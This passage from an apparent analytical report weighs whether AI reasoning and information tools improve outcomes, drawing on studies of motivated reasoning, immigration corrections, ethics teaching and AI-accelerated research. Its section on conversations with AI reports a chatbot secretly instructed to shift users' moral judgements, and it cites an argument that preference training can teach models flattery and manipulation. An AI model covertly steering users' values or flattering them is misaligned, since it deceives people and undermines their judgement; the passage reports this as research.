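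Records of enslaved people also helped to end slavery in the British colonies. In a House of Commons debate in April 1831, recorded in Hansard as *Negro Slavery*, the abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton used population figures to make his case. The enslaved population of eleven colonies had fallen from 558,194 to 497,975 in twelve years, while the free Black population was growing. An account on The Victorian Web probably overstates the effect of these figures when it credits them with giving slavery its "death-blow", because a large rebellion in Jamaica and years of campaigning also mattered. Still, the figures reached people in London who had power over the planters and did not share all their interests.

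Buxton's statistics were also less conclusive than they looked. The Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* describes research by the historian J. R. Ward, who divides Jamaica's enslaved people into those born in Africa and those born in the Caribbean. Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807, so the African-born group was ageing and no new arrivals replaced those who died. This explains most of the excess of deaths over births. By the late 1820s the Jamaican-born population was replacing itself. A better analyst in 1831 could have weakened one of the abolitionists' best arguments, though slavery would have been just as wrong.

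### Breeding and production in animal farming

The largest present-day example is animal farming, at least for people who think animals matter morally. Farmers kill more than 75 billion chickens a year, up from about 6.6 billion in 1961, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and that number has been growing by roughly 2% a year. They also kill about 1.5 billion pigs a year and, on rough estimates, 80 to 170 billion fish.

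Science made much of this growth possible. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds about 4.2. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed per kilogram gained. Heavier birds supply more meat, so breeding alone could have reduced the number of chickens killed, but chicken became so cheap that people ate far more of it.

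Some of that efficiency harmed the birds. When researchers at the University of Bristol examined 51,000 chickens on British farms in the 2000s, about 28% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk. Farmers keep the parents of meat chickens hungry because these birds inherit the same appetite and would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted.

Some production science helps animals. In the United States, about 18% of meat chickens died before slaughter in 1925, compared with around 5% in recent years, according to the industry's National Chicken Council. Vaccines and better housing account for much of the decline. Farmers earn nothing from a dead chicken, so they share the bird's interest in its survival. Their interests conflict when a painful method is cheaper. Breeders knew for decades that fast growth strained the birds' legs, but they worked on the problem mainly when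 lameness cost money or customers complained. Better knowledge helped them produce cheap food without changing that aim.

Shoppers may contribute to the suffering of farmed animals partly by mistake. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with the moral status of animals, 75% of American adults said they usually bought products from animals treated humanely. The institute estimates that about 99% of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms. Many of these shoppers must be wrong about what they buy, unless they have a very low standard for humane treatment. Correcting them would help animals only if they then changed what they bought.

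Cheap food also doesn't have to come from animals. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors did the work for less. This happened without anyone having to persuade farmers to care more about horses. If researchers made a convincing substitute for chicken at half the price, food companies would empty many of their chicken sheds while still aiming to sell cheap food. Whether a food company's competence harms animals therefore depends partly on which methods are cheapest, and AI tools could make either animal farming or its alternatives cheaper.

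### Why a count of cases cannot settle the matter

Counting these cases would not reliably show whether mistakes or aims cause more harm, because they are not a random sample. Seltzer and Anderson looked for misuse of population data and warn that their cases may not be representative. Rosenthal chose "exceptional cases", such as the largest plantations and those with the most diligent records. Harvard Magazine notes that papers sent to owners in England survived much better than the daily records left in the humid West Indies. Careless plantations were also less likely to leave an archive, so the surviving evidence makes slavery look better managed than it probably was.

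Averted harms are even harder to find. Beijing's response to the 1954 floods may have prevented a famine, but it appears in the story of the Great Leap Forward only because Fan and colleagues needed a comparison. Suppose that good information prevents 90 disasters in a century and makes 10 atrocities worse. If historians write about all 10 atrocities and only 5 of the prevented disasters, a reader will conclude that information does harm twice as often as good. The bias can also make information look better than it is. Some plots fail because the plotters are badly informed, and people who survive because the police had the wrong address may never find out why.

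Counting cases also gives a famine that killed tens of millions the same weight as a much smaller wrong. Weighting cases by the number of victims fixes this, but then one or two enormous cases determine the result.

The harm in a single case also cannot always be divided between mistakes and aims. Suppose that 10 million people died in a famine because officials hid it and their leader cared too little to look for it. If either honest reports or a more caring leader would have saved them all, then mistakes and aims each account for the whole toll, and it can't be split between them. Economists' percentages for the causes of the Chinese famine have a similar limit, because the causes they measure may overlap.

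The cases are more useful for showing where information helps. Honest harvest figures would have done the most good under a government that still wanted its peasants to live. Address lists did harm because the police wanted to deport the people on them, and population returns did good when they reached a parliament that could overrule the planters. A developer would need to know who will use a tool and what they want from it, and can't learn that from a general rule about how common malice is.

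### How the verdict depends on who counts

Each of these judgements also depends on a view about whose welfare matters. A planter in 1850 who ignored the welfare of enslaved people could have concluded that better plantation management was good for the world, because it brought cheap cotton to the mills and money to white families. Hardly anyone would defend that standard now, but people still disagree about whether animals' welfare matters.

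The three-actor country shows how much this can matter if an animal-farming industry with the same power replaces its mining company. If only people count, the industry might have an alignment of +0.1, because it provides cheap food and jobs but also pollutes rivers. If animals also count, it might be −0.6. Every actor's decision quality again rises by 0.5.

| Actor | Power | Alignment if only people count | Effect of the tools | Alignment if animals count | Effect of the tools |
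|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.100 | +0.4 | +0.100 |
| Animal-farming industry | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.015 | −0.6 | −0.090 |
| Militia | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.080 | −0.8 | −0.080 |
| Whole country | 1.0 | +0.07 (average) | +0.035 | −0.14 (average) | −0.070 |

The same tools, with the same effects, do good by one standard and harm by the other. The result changes from good to harm once the industry's alignment falls below about −0.13, so a person can reach the second answer without thinking that animals matter as much as people. The table also uses a favourable figure for the government, which might subsidise the industry. If counting animals lowered the government's alignment from +0.4 to +0.2, the tools would do 0.12 of harm instead of 0.07.

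Someone who is unsure could average the two standards according to how plausible each seems. If w is the probability they give to the standard that counts animals, the country's average alignment is:

mean(a) = 0.07 − 0.21w

This reaches zero when w is one third. A person who thinks there is a 40% chance that animals count in this way should therefore expect equally shared tools to do harm, even though they think the tools probably do good. Some philosophers object to averaging moral standards like this, partly because a standard that counts billions of chickens can dominate the result even when it seems improbable. The numbers are also invented, and a country with a weaker militia could do better by both standards.

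People who count animals' welfare also reach different results. Some think that bringing an animal into existence is good if its life is worth living, so a farm that raises cattle on open pasture might have a positive alignment even though it kills them. Few would say this of a shed full of lame chickens, but the answer depends on how bad the chickens' lives are, which better research could help to settle.

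## Whether better information and reasoning change what people value

In the hypothetical country, a small improvement in everyone's aims was enough to offset the loss that occurred when the militia gained most from the tools. If knowing more and reasoning better also leads people to want better things, the tools might produce that improvement on their own.

Many experiments are relevant to this question, but few measure values directly. Researchers usually measure a factual belief (how many immigrants live here?), an attitude (should the country admit fewer?) or behaviour (did this person give money to a charity for immigrants?). Any of these can change while values stay the same. For example, the councillor who opposed the needle clinic might vote for it after reading better evidence, with the same values as before.

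### Whether skilled reasoners are more partisan

Better reasoning could make matters worse if people mostly use it to defend what their side already thinks. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues seemed to find this in a 2013 experiment with 1,111 American adults, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each person then read a table of results from an invented study.

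Some participants read that the invented study had tested a skin cream. Such a table might show that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream looks effective if you compare the 200 users who got better with the 80 who got worse, or with the 100 non-users who got better. But only 71% of users improved, compared with 83% of non-users. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both comparisons would give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong.

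Other people saw the same numbers presented as an invented study comparing cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. The correct answer was either that crime had fallen or that it had risen. Numerate people did much better than others on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

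Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accepted the quick, wrong answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic only when they didn't. They argue that this can make sense for an individual. One voter's opinion on guns has almost no effect on crime, but she might lose friends if she disagrees with them. If Kahan and colleagues are right, an AI tool that checks evidence could make partisans more extreme, because people would consult it only when they disliked the first answer.

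The finding has not held up well. Even in the original experiment, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists ten earlier attempts to replicate the finding: one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Kahan and Peters had blamed the failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and added tables about health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

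People were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the political bias was about 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the opposite of the original pattern, in which more numerate people were more biased, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

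A November 2025 study of 504 people in the UK, listed in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Cognitive control by NOMIS researchers* (2025), again found that people favour information that suits their politics. It described the effect of careful reflection on this bias as contested. Still, the large replication is better evidence than the original, and it removes one of the main reasons to fear that better reasoning makes people more partisan.

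These experiments tested whether people could read a table, so they don't show that better reasoning improves values. Someone can correctly conclude that a gun ban increased crime and still support the ban because she hates guns.

### Correcting facts about immigrants

Immigration is a useful test of whether facts change attitudes, because people's mistakes about it are large. In a summary for Good Authority, the political scientist John Sides reports that Americans in one study thought 28% of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12%. People who give higher estimates also tend to like immigration less. If the mistake causes the hostility, as Buchanan's work on false beliefs might suggest, correcting the mistake should reduce the hostility.

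*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. Some people only guessed how many of every 100 US residents were born abroad. Others read the Census Bureau's figure, with or without guessing first. People believed the correction. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the figure and by 11 among people whose guesses the researchers explicitly corrected, according to an article by Sides excerpted in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018).

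The information hardly changed people's attitudes to immigration. The 2016 version by Hopkins and colleagues gives results from four of the experiments on a five-point scale, where 5 means that the country should admit far fewer immigrants. In 2006, the correction made people 0.24 points more hostile to immigration. In 2008, the information made them 0.29 points less hostile. Two larger experiments followed in 2010, with about 1,860 people altogether. On average, people who read the figure were 0.10 points more hostile than people who only guessed, with a standard error of 0.07. That difference could easily be chance, but the information is unlikely to have softened attitudes by more than about 0.04 points. For comparison, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by 0.58 points. Even the people who had overestimated the most did not change their attitudes much.

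A correction can fail in two ways, which a simple equation separates:

change in attitude = change in belief × how much the attitude depends on that belief

People's beliefs changed a good deal in these experiments, but their attitudes apparently didn't depend on those beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that hostility to immigration may cause the overestimates rather than result from them. Someone who dislikes immigration may guess a high number because it feels right, and will still dislike immigration after hearing a lower one.

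Attitudes may depend more on what people think immigrants are like. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, ran two online experiments in the United States, the first with 1,193 people. Participants estimated the immigrant share of the population, the share who were undocumented, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English. Half of them then saw the correct figures next to their guesses. In the first experiment, participants guessed that about 24% of immigrants were unemployed, when the true figure was about 6%.

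This information did improve attitudes towards legal immigrants, mostly among Republicans and others who had started out more hostile. Research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers, might instead lead one to expect people to resist facts that go against their politics. An early summary of the research, quoted by the Adam Smith Institute, puts the effects at about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person ahead of about 60% of those who didn't get the information. People also gave more money to a charity that helps immigrants, but were no more willing to sign a petition for immigration reform. The effects were still there when Grigorieff and colleagues surveyed people from the second experiment again four weeks later.

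However, facts about immigrants' circumstances don't always change people's attitudes. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) told Americans how much Mexican immigrants actually use welfare, and their attitudes to immigration changed little. The researchers attribute this to "motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts", which could also explain why a councillor keeps finding new objections to a needle clinic. They also reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that muted effects are normal, with one notable exception.

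Even where the facts improved attitudes toward immigrants, they probably didn't change anyone's values. Grigorieff and colleagues chose these five statistics partly because Americans prefer immigrants who have jobs, have legal papers and speak English. People learned that immigrants fit this description better than they had thought. Grigorieff and colleagues didn't expect the statistics to improve attitudes much toward undocumented immigrants, who don't fit it. If immigrants' true unemployment rate had been higher than people guessed, an equally accurate correction might have made people more hostile.

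### Learning what other people think

Correcting beliefs about other people's opinions had a clearer effect on behaviour in Saudi Arabia. In 2017, fewer than 15% of Saudi women had jobs, and husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives worked. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group had agreed. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but keep quiet about it because each thinks he is in a minority.

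Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random half of the men how many people in their group had agreed. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who weren't told, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated the support around them.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. About 16% of informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of uninformed men. About 6% of informed men said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1% of uninformed men. The sample was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

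A second experiment measured women's own choices rather than relying on what husbands said. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey approved of women working outside the home. About 33% of these women chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the others. According to the company's records, about 26% of the women who were told turned up for the mall job, compared with 15% of those who weren't.

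Approval of women working may be more limited than these figures suggest. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey at King Saud University in which students also underestimated support for women working, but the patterns were markedly different on questions about how a mother's job affects her family. A man might think women should be allowed to work and still not want his own children's mother to work.

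Most of the men in Riyadh already approved of women working, so the information mainly helped them act on a value they had. Among the 65 who had objected at the start, those who got the information were also about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the job service, but with so few men this could be chance. Bursztyn and colleagues didn't ask whether these men had changed their minds, so the men may simply have cared about their neighbours' opinion.

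By the standard that women should be free to choose whether to work, this was a moral gain. But the gain depended on what people privately wanted. If most people in a town secretly wanted to drive out a minority, and each thought he was the only one, an accurate opinion poll could give them the confidence to do it. An AI tool that makes opinion polls cheap would reveal a cruel majority just as well as a decent one.

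### Studying ethics

Moral arguments might change values that factual information does not. If so, we would expect ethics professors to behave unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, compared American ethics professors with other philosophers and, for some questions, with professors in other fields. They used 18 measures, including how often people voted, answered students' emails, gave blood, called their mothers and left rubbish behind at conferences.

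Schwitzgebel and Rust found no significant difference between ethicists and other philosophers on 15 of the measures. The results on charity were mixed, and ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries. Across 17 of the measures combined, ethicists had broken a norm in 20.8% of more than 8,000 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of more than 9,000.

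The ethicists tended to hold stricter views. For example, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Schönegger and Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists there held stricter views on some issues and more lenient views on others. Vegetarianism was the only issue on which they both held stricter views and reported acting on them.

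These comparisons can't show that studying ethics has no effect, because people who become ethicists might have behaved worse than average if they had studied something else. Many of the measures also concern small courtesies, and someone who leaves a coffee cup under a chair might still refuse to inform on a neighbour. But the results make it hard to believe that years of moral argument reliably produce better conduct.

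Experiments with students are more encouraging. In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues divided 1,143 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other had a similar lesson on giving to charity. The researchers then looked at what students bought at campus restaurants. The same year, Jalil and colleagues tested a lesson on meat's effects on climate and health with 215 economics students at Occidental College. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes both experiments and reports a new one in Riverside.

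| Experiment | Purchases with meat before the lesson | After the lesson | Students without the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, 2020 | 28% | 25% | No change |
| Occidental College, 2020 | About 58% | About 54% | 65–67% throughout |
| Riverside, 2023 | 30% | 23% | 31% before, 30% after |

The new experiment covered 730 students, but the researchers had purchase records for only 113 of them. They compared these records with those of 226 students who weren't taking the classes, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly assigned group. Half of the students in the experiment also watched a video with footage of factory farms. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases among students who saw the video, and from 30% to 25% among those who only read and discussed the article. The smaller drop was barely statistically significant, so it is less certain that reading and discussing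 the article works without the video.

Students' opinions changed more than what they bought for lunch. Before the lesson, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, and a few days afterwards 54% did. But the students who agreed still bought meat in 20% of their purchases, not much less than the 26% among those who didn't. Students may also have influenced one another. The share who anonymously promised at the end of class to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. In one group, a student stood up and announced the promise, which seemed to encourage others.

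This is probably the best evidence that moral argument can change everyday behaviour, but it is unclear whether the students' values changed. Some may have learned how factory farms treat animals. Others may always have thought it wrong to make animals suffer for a trivial reason, and only then applied that belief to what they ate. Rachels's argument depends on both facts and values, and the purchase records can't show which persuaded the students.

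### Conversations with AI

A chatbot can reply to each person's own reasons, which an article can't do. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it using evidence. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) reports that belief fell by 19.4% after three rounds of conversation, compared with 2.9% in a control group. The effect was just as strong two months later, and it also appeared in people who considered the theory very important to their worldview.

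This correction was much more successful than most, but it changed a belief about facts. A man who stops believing that a secret group controls the government may be less likely to attack the people he suspected, even if he doesn't care more about anyone than he did before.

Jeboda and colleagues tried to change whom people regard as one of their own, which is closer to a value. They had 658 White Americans without Latin American roots talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five rounds. The chatbot presented immigrants from Latin America to some participants as fellow Americans, to others as both Latin American and American, and to others as a culturally separate group. A control group discussed everyday technology.

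Both inclusive conversations made participants less likely to think of the immigrants as a separate group and more willing, by their own account, to act on the immigrants' behalf. But the conversations had no significant effect on participants' beliefs about the value of diversity or on what they did when given a chance to help. Participants whose language came to resemble the chatbot's talk of separate cultures tended to be less willing to help, though this correlation doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

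Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgements directly. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For comparison, participants also talked with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions. The average ratings below are for the 26 people who had all three kinds of conversation and came back two weeks later.

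| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on the chatbot's instructions. Their views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less.

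A weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations can't show how large this drift was, because the ratings in them started near the middle. Teng and colleagues write that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. But with so few participants, the result would be more convincing if a chatbot could also push moderate ratings towards the extremes.

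Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing and no less likeable than the neutral one. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but the evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

Deliberation tools are meant to bring a group together without pushing it in a chosen direction. In 2024, Michael Tessler and colleagues reported tests of the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator from Google DeepMind. The tests involved 5,734 people in Britain, who discussed political and social questions. Participants preferred the machine's statements of their common ground to those written by human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also often moved closer together.

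Agreement is useful for a group that has to make a decision, but it isn't a moral improvement in itself. People may agree because they understand each other better or because the minority gave way. They may also agree on something unfair to people who weren't in the discussion.

### Whether the changes are improvements

Judging whether these people's values got better requires a moral standard. A student who buys less chicken has improved only if animals' welfare matters. Many people would welcome the shift towards treating immigrants as fellow Americans, but someone who thinks a nation should protect a distinct culture might see it as a loss.

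We can learn something without settling these disputes by asking whether a method would work just as well in the opposite direction. Teng and colleagues' chatbot apparently could make people stricter or more lenient on request. Jeboda and colleagues describe research by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that language models were at least as good as humans at arguing for left-wing or right-wing positions on issues such as deportation. A tool like this moves people's attitudes towards whatever its operator wants. In terms of the model, it could raise or lower the alignment of everyone who uses it.

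Factual corrections are somewhat safer, because a chatbot defending a true claim has real evidence to offer. But an operator can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. The five statistics about immigrants were accurate, but an opponent of immigration could pick five other accurate ones.

The lessons on the ethics of eating meat are harder to interpret. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the subject partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected any effect to be in that direction. That agreement is some evidence that the arguments are good. But the experiments didn't include a lesson defending meat-eating, so they can't show whether students responded to the quality of the arguments or would have been persuaded by any confident set of readings.

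It also matters whether people would stand by a change if they knew how it came about. The Riverside students knew they were in an ethics class and could reject an argument they had read for themselves, as many did. The Hong Kong participants didn't know the chatbot had instructions to change their minds. Some might have taken back their new ratings if told, and a change that depends on people not knowing its cause is unlikely to be moral progress.

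### How long the changes last

Information seems to affect behaviour most when people already want to act differently and something specific is stopping them. The Saudi men approved of women working but feared their neighbours' disapproval, and learning one number removed much of that fear. The Americans who learned the true number of immigrants had no wish to become more welcoming. If this is right, better information will much more often help people live up to their existing values than give them new ones.

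We know less about how long such effects last. Teng and colleagues still found an effect after two weeks, Grigorieff and colleagues after four weeks, Costello and colleagues after two months, and Bursztyn and colleagues after up to five months. But when Jalil and colleagues followed the Occidental students' purchases over a whole academic year, they found that meat purchases slowly returned to roughly their old level. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had planned to look for effects after a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic made the data unavailable. The effects in the first four studies may also have faded after the researchers stopped measuring them.

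A change in what people think their neighbours believe could last longer than a change in one person's opinion, because it can reinforce itself. Each Saudi woman who takes a job makes it easier for the next husband to see that others approve of women working. A student who gives up chicken while all her friends keep eating it has no such reinforcement and must make the decision again at every meal.

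### From experiments to societies

Laboratory experiments are weak evidence of how these tools would affect a whole society. In an experiment, researchers decide who talks to the chatbot and what it argues. Elsewhere, people choose their own tools, and those who dislike having their beliefs challenged can choose one that agrees with them. Political opponents will also each have chatbots. If those chatbots are equally persuasive, their effects may largely cancel out, even though an experiment testing only one side's chatbot would show a clear effect.

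The people who take part in experiments also aren't the ones whose aims matter most in the model, which weights each actor's alignment by its power. The militia's leaders, for example, probably wouldn't sign up. In the case where the militia gained most from the tools, everyone's alignment had to rise by about 0.063 to cancel the loss. Suppose conversations with an AI raise alignment by 0.1, but only among people who hold a third of the country's power, and half of the effect fades. Average alignment then rises by about 0.017, roughly a quarter of the rise needed.

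Small effects could also add up. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3% less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. A few successful examples may persuade politicians to change a law, which would then affect people who never used the tool.

Saudi Arabia shows how hard it is to trace such effects. The share of Saudi women who were working or looking for work was about 18% in 2017 and roughly doubled over the next five years. That fits the idea that many families had been waiting for permission. But in those years the government also let women drive, relaxed the rules on male guardianship and pushed employers to hire women. The experiments in Riyadh make it plausible that the change went faster because most men already approved, but they can't show how much would have changed if the government had only published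 the opinion polls.

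## Whether the tools speed up dangerous technology more than caution

Even people without bad aims can cause a catastrophe if they get a dangerous technology before they have learned to handle it. AI tools for reasoning and coordination could make that more likely, because the scientists who develop such technology would use them too. But the tools could also help people foresee the danger and agree to slow down. Most of the debate is about advanced AI itself, which many of its developers think could be disastrous if it arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

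### How a useful tool could leave less time to prepare

Research on a helpful tool can also improve dangerous AI systems. 80,000 Hours wants more people to build AI forecasters, but worries that very good ones could make AI better at planning. A planner has to predict the result of each available action, then choose the action with the best result. A team that teaches a model to predict what protesters will do if the government sends in police has therefore built much of a system that could plan the police operation. Training data collected for a helpful tool can have the same effect. Forethought suggests collecting researchers' working notes so that AI can learn to automate useful fields, but a model that learned to do research from those notes might apply some of that skill to building better AI.

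Tools can also draw money and attention to AI. An impressive forecasting tool might convince investors that the whole field is worth more than they had thought. 80,000 Hours considers this effect very small compared with the billions that companies already spend. If a project spends 20 million dollars in an industry that spends 200 billion, and progress is proportional to spending, the project would bring advanced AI about two and a half hours closer over three years. If it became famous and attracted 100 times its own budget, the figure would be about 11 days. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt add in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that such projects also slow the field a little by hiring talented people who might otherwise have made AI more capable.

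Finally, the tools could help AI companies run better. Researchers lose time to failed experiments, faulty equipment and colleagues who don't answer questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as AI agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions and spent the time improving its systems. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation.

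OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), included a survey about what researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Coding agents are different from forecasters and mediators, but researchers would probably value a forecaster that predicted which experiments would fail just as much. Developers would find this route the hardest to block, because they can avoid research that improves AI planning but can't easily sell a general forecasting service to everyone except AI companies.

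### Weighing an earlier tool against lost time

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose a test for tools that might speed up AI noticeably. Developers should compare the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would have been if AI had arrived later. As a formula, a tool is worth building if:

b > m × c

Here b is how many percentage points the tool takes off the chance of disaster, m is how many months of preparation are lost because of it, and c is how many percentage points each lost month adds to that chance.

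Suppose a forecasting tool reduces the chance of a disastrous decision by one percentage point but brings dangerous AI half a month closer. If each lost month adds two points of risk, the benefit and the harm are equal. Someone who thinks a lost month adds only half a point should build the tool, because losing half a month then adds only a quarter of a point. If a lost month adds five points, losing half a month adds two and a half, and the tool does more harm than good.

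Under this test, a project's small size is a weaker defence than it first appears, because a project that brings AI only two and a half hours closer may also do only a tiny amount of good. The defence therefore depends on 80,000 Hours' further claim that a small group can have an outsized effect on humanity's decisions, which is plausible mainly for tools that few other people are building.

A loss of half a month is quite possible for a tool that AI companies use. If dangerous AI is 24 months away and the tool makes research 2% faster, it will arrive in about 23.5 months. But the tool may also speed up preparation. If g is the proportional speed-up of dangerous research and h is the speed-up of preparation, then the amount of preparation people complete in time, measured in months of work at the old speed, is:

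24 × (1 + h) / (1 + g)

If AI tools speed up both a dangerous technology and the preparation for it by 2%, people still finish 24 months' worth of preparation before the technology arrives. With the technology still 2% faster, they finish about 24.7 months' worth if preparation speeds up by 5%, but only 23.5 if it doesn't speed up at all. Safety researchers can probably use a good forecasting tool as well as their colleagues can. It is harder to speed up a parliament that sits on fixed dates or a treaty that needs two suspicious governments to trust each other.

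The value of c also depends on what people do with the time. A month in which companies secure their models against theft is worth more than one in which everyone waits. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that going without useful AI will do more harm as AI does more of the world's important work, so a tool that fails the test this year could pass it later.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

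Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's strategy is a form of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. A small change in timing can be enough to reverse the order. Suppose a dangerous AI capability will arrive in 24 months and a reliable way to check compliance with AI treaties in 25. If developers speed up the checking system by two months, it will arrive first, even if their work also brings the dangerous capability half a month closer.

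They may have room to do this because inventions often sit unused. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Scientists had proved the basic technology by the mid-2000s, but the first COVID-19 vaccines based on it came almost a year into the pandemic. There could be a similar delay between when AI becomes able to inspect a laboratory and when two governments have a working AI inspector.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that outsiders may speed up a tool by only weeks or months if companies already have good reason to build it. Companies might also cut their own spending on a tool once someone else pays for it, and a new generation of AI could make the work obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect larger speedups for tools with little commercial demand. An investment bank will pay for forecasts of share prices, but fewer customers want a system that helps them reason about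 ethics.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think slowing down dangerous technology should be part of the effort, but they find speeding up protective technology more promising because it provokes less opposition and anyone can start without permission. Slowing a technology down requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because one company that keeps developing it can still make the breakthrough.

### Dai's argument about fields with quick answers

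The computer engineer Wei Dai argued in online discussions in 2026 that AI is already changing the order of progress for the worse. In his view, it speeds up fields where people can check answers quickly and easily, such as mathematics and programming, but does much less for philosophy and long-term strategy. People would get more powerful technology without becoming much wiser about using it.

The way companies train AI could explain this pattern. A model tries a programming problem many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the successful methods more likely. The company can repeat this millions of times without asking a human. But nobody has a program that can test whether future people matter as much as living ones, and it takes 20 years to see whether a 20-year strategy succeeds.

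Companies can still train a model on which answers people prefer, but it may learn to flatter them or give arguments that merely sound good. Dai therefore counts manipulating people among the fields with fast feedback, so AI could become more persuasive about ethics without understanding it better. He says he can't trust an AI to tell him whether a paper's conclusions are reasonable when he doesn't know the field.

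He also points out that trying to fix this could bring dangerous AI closer. Current AI needs far more examples than a human to learn a skill, which is a much bigger problem in philosophy than in programming because good examples of philosophy are scarce. A method that let AI learn good judgement from a few examples might also let it learn everything else faster.

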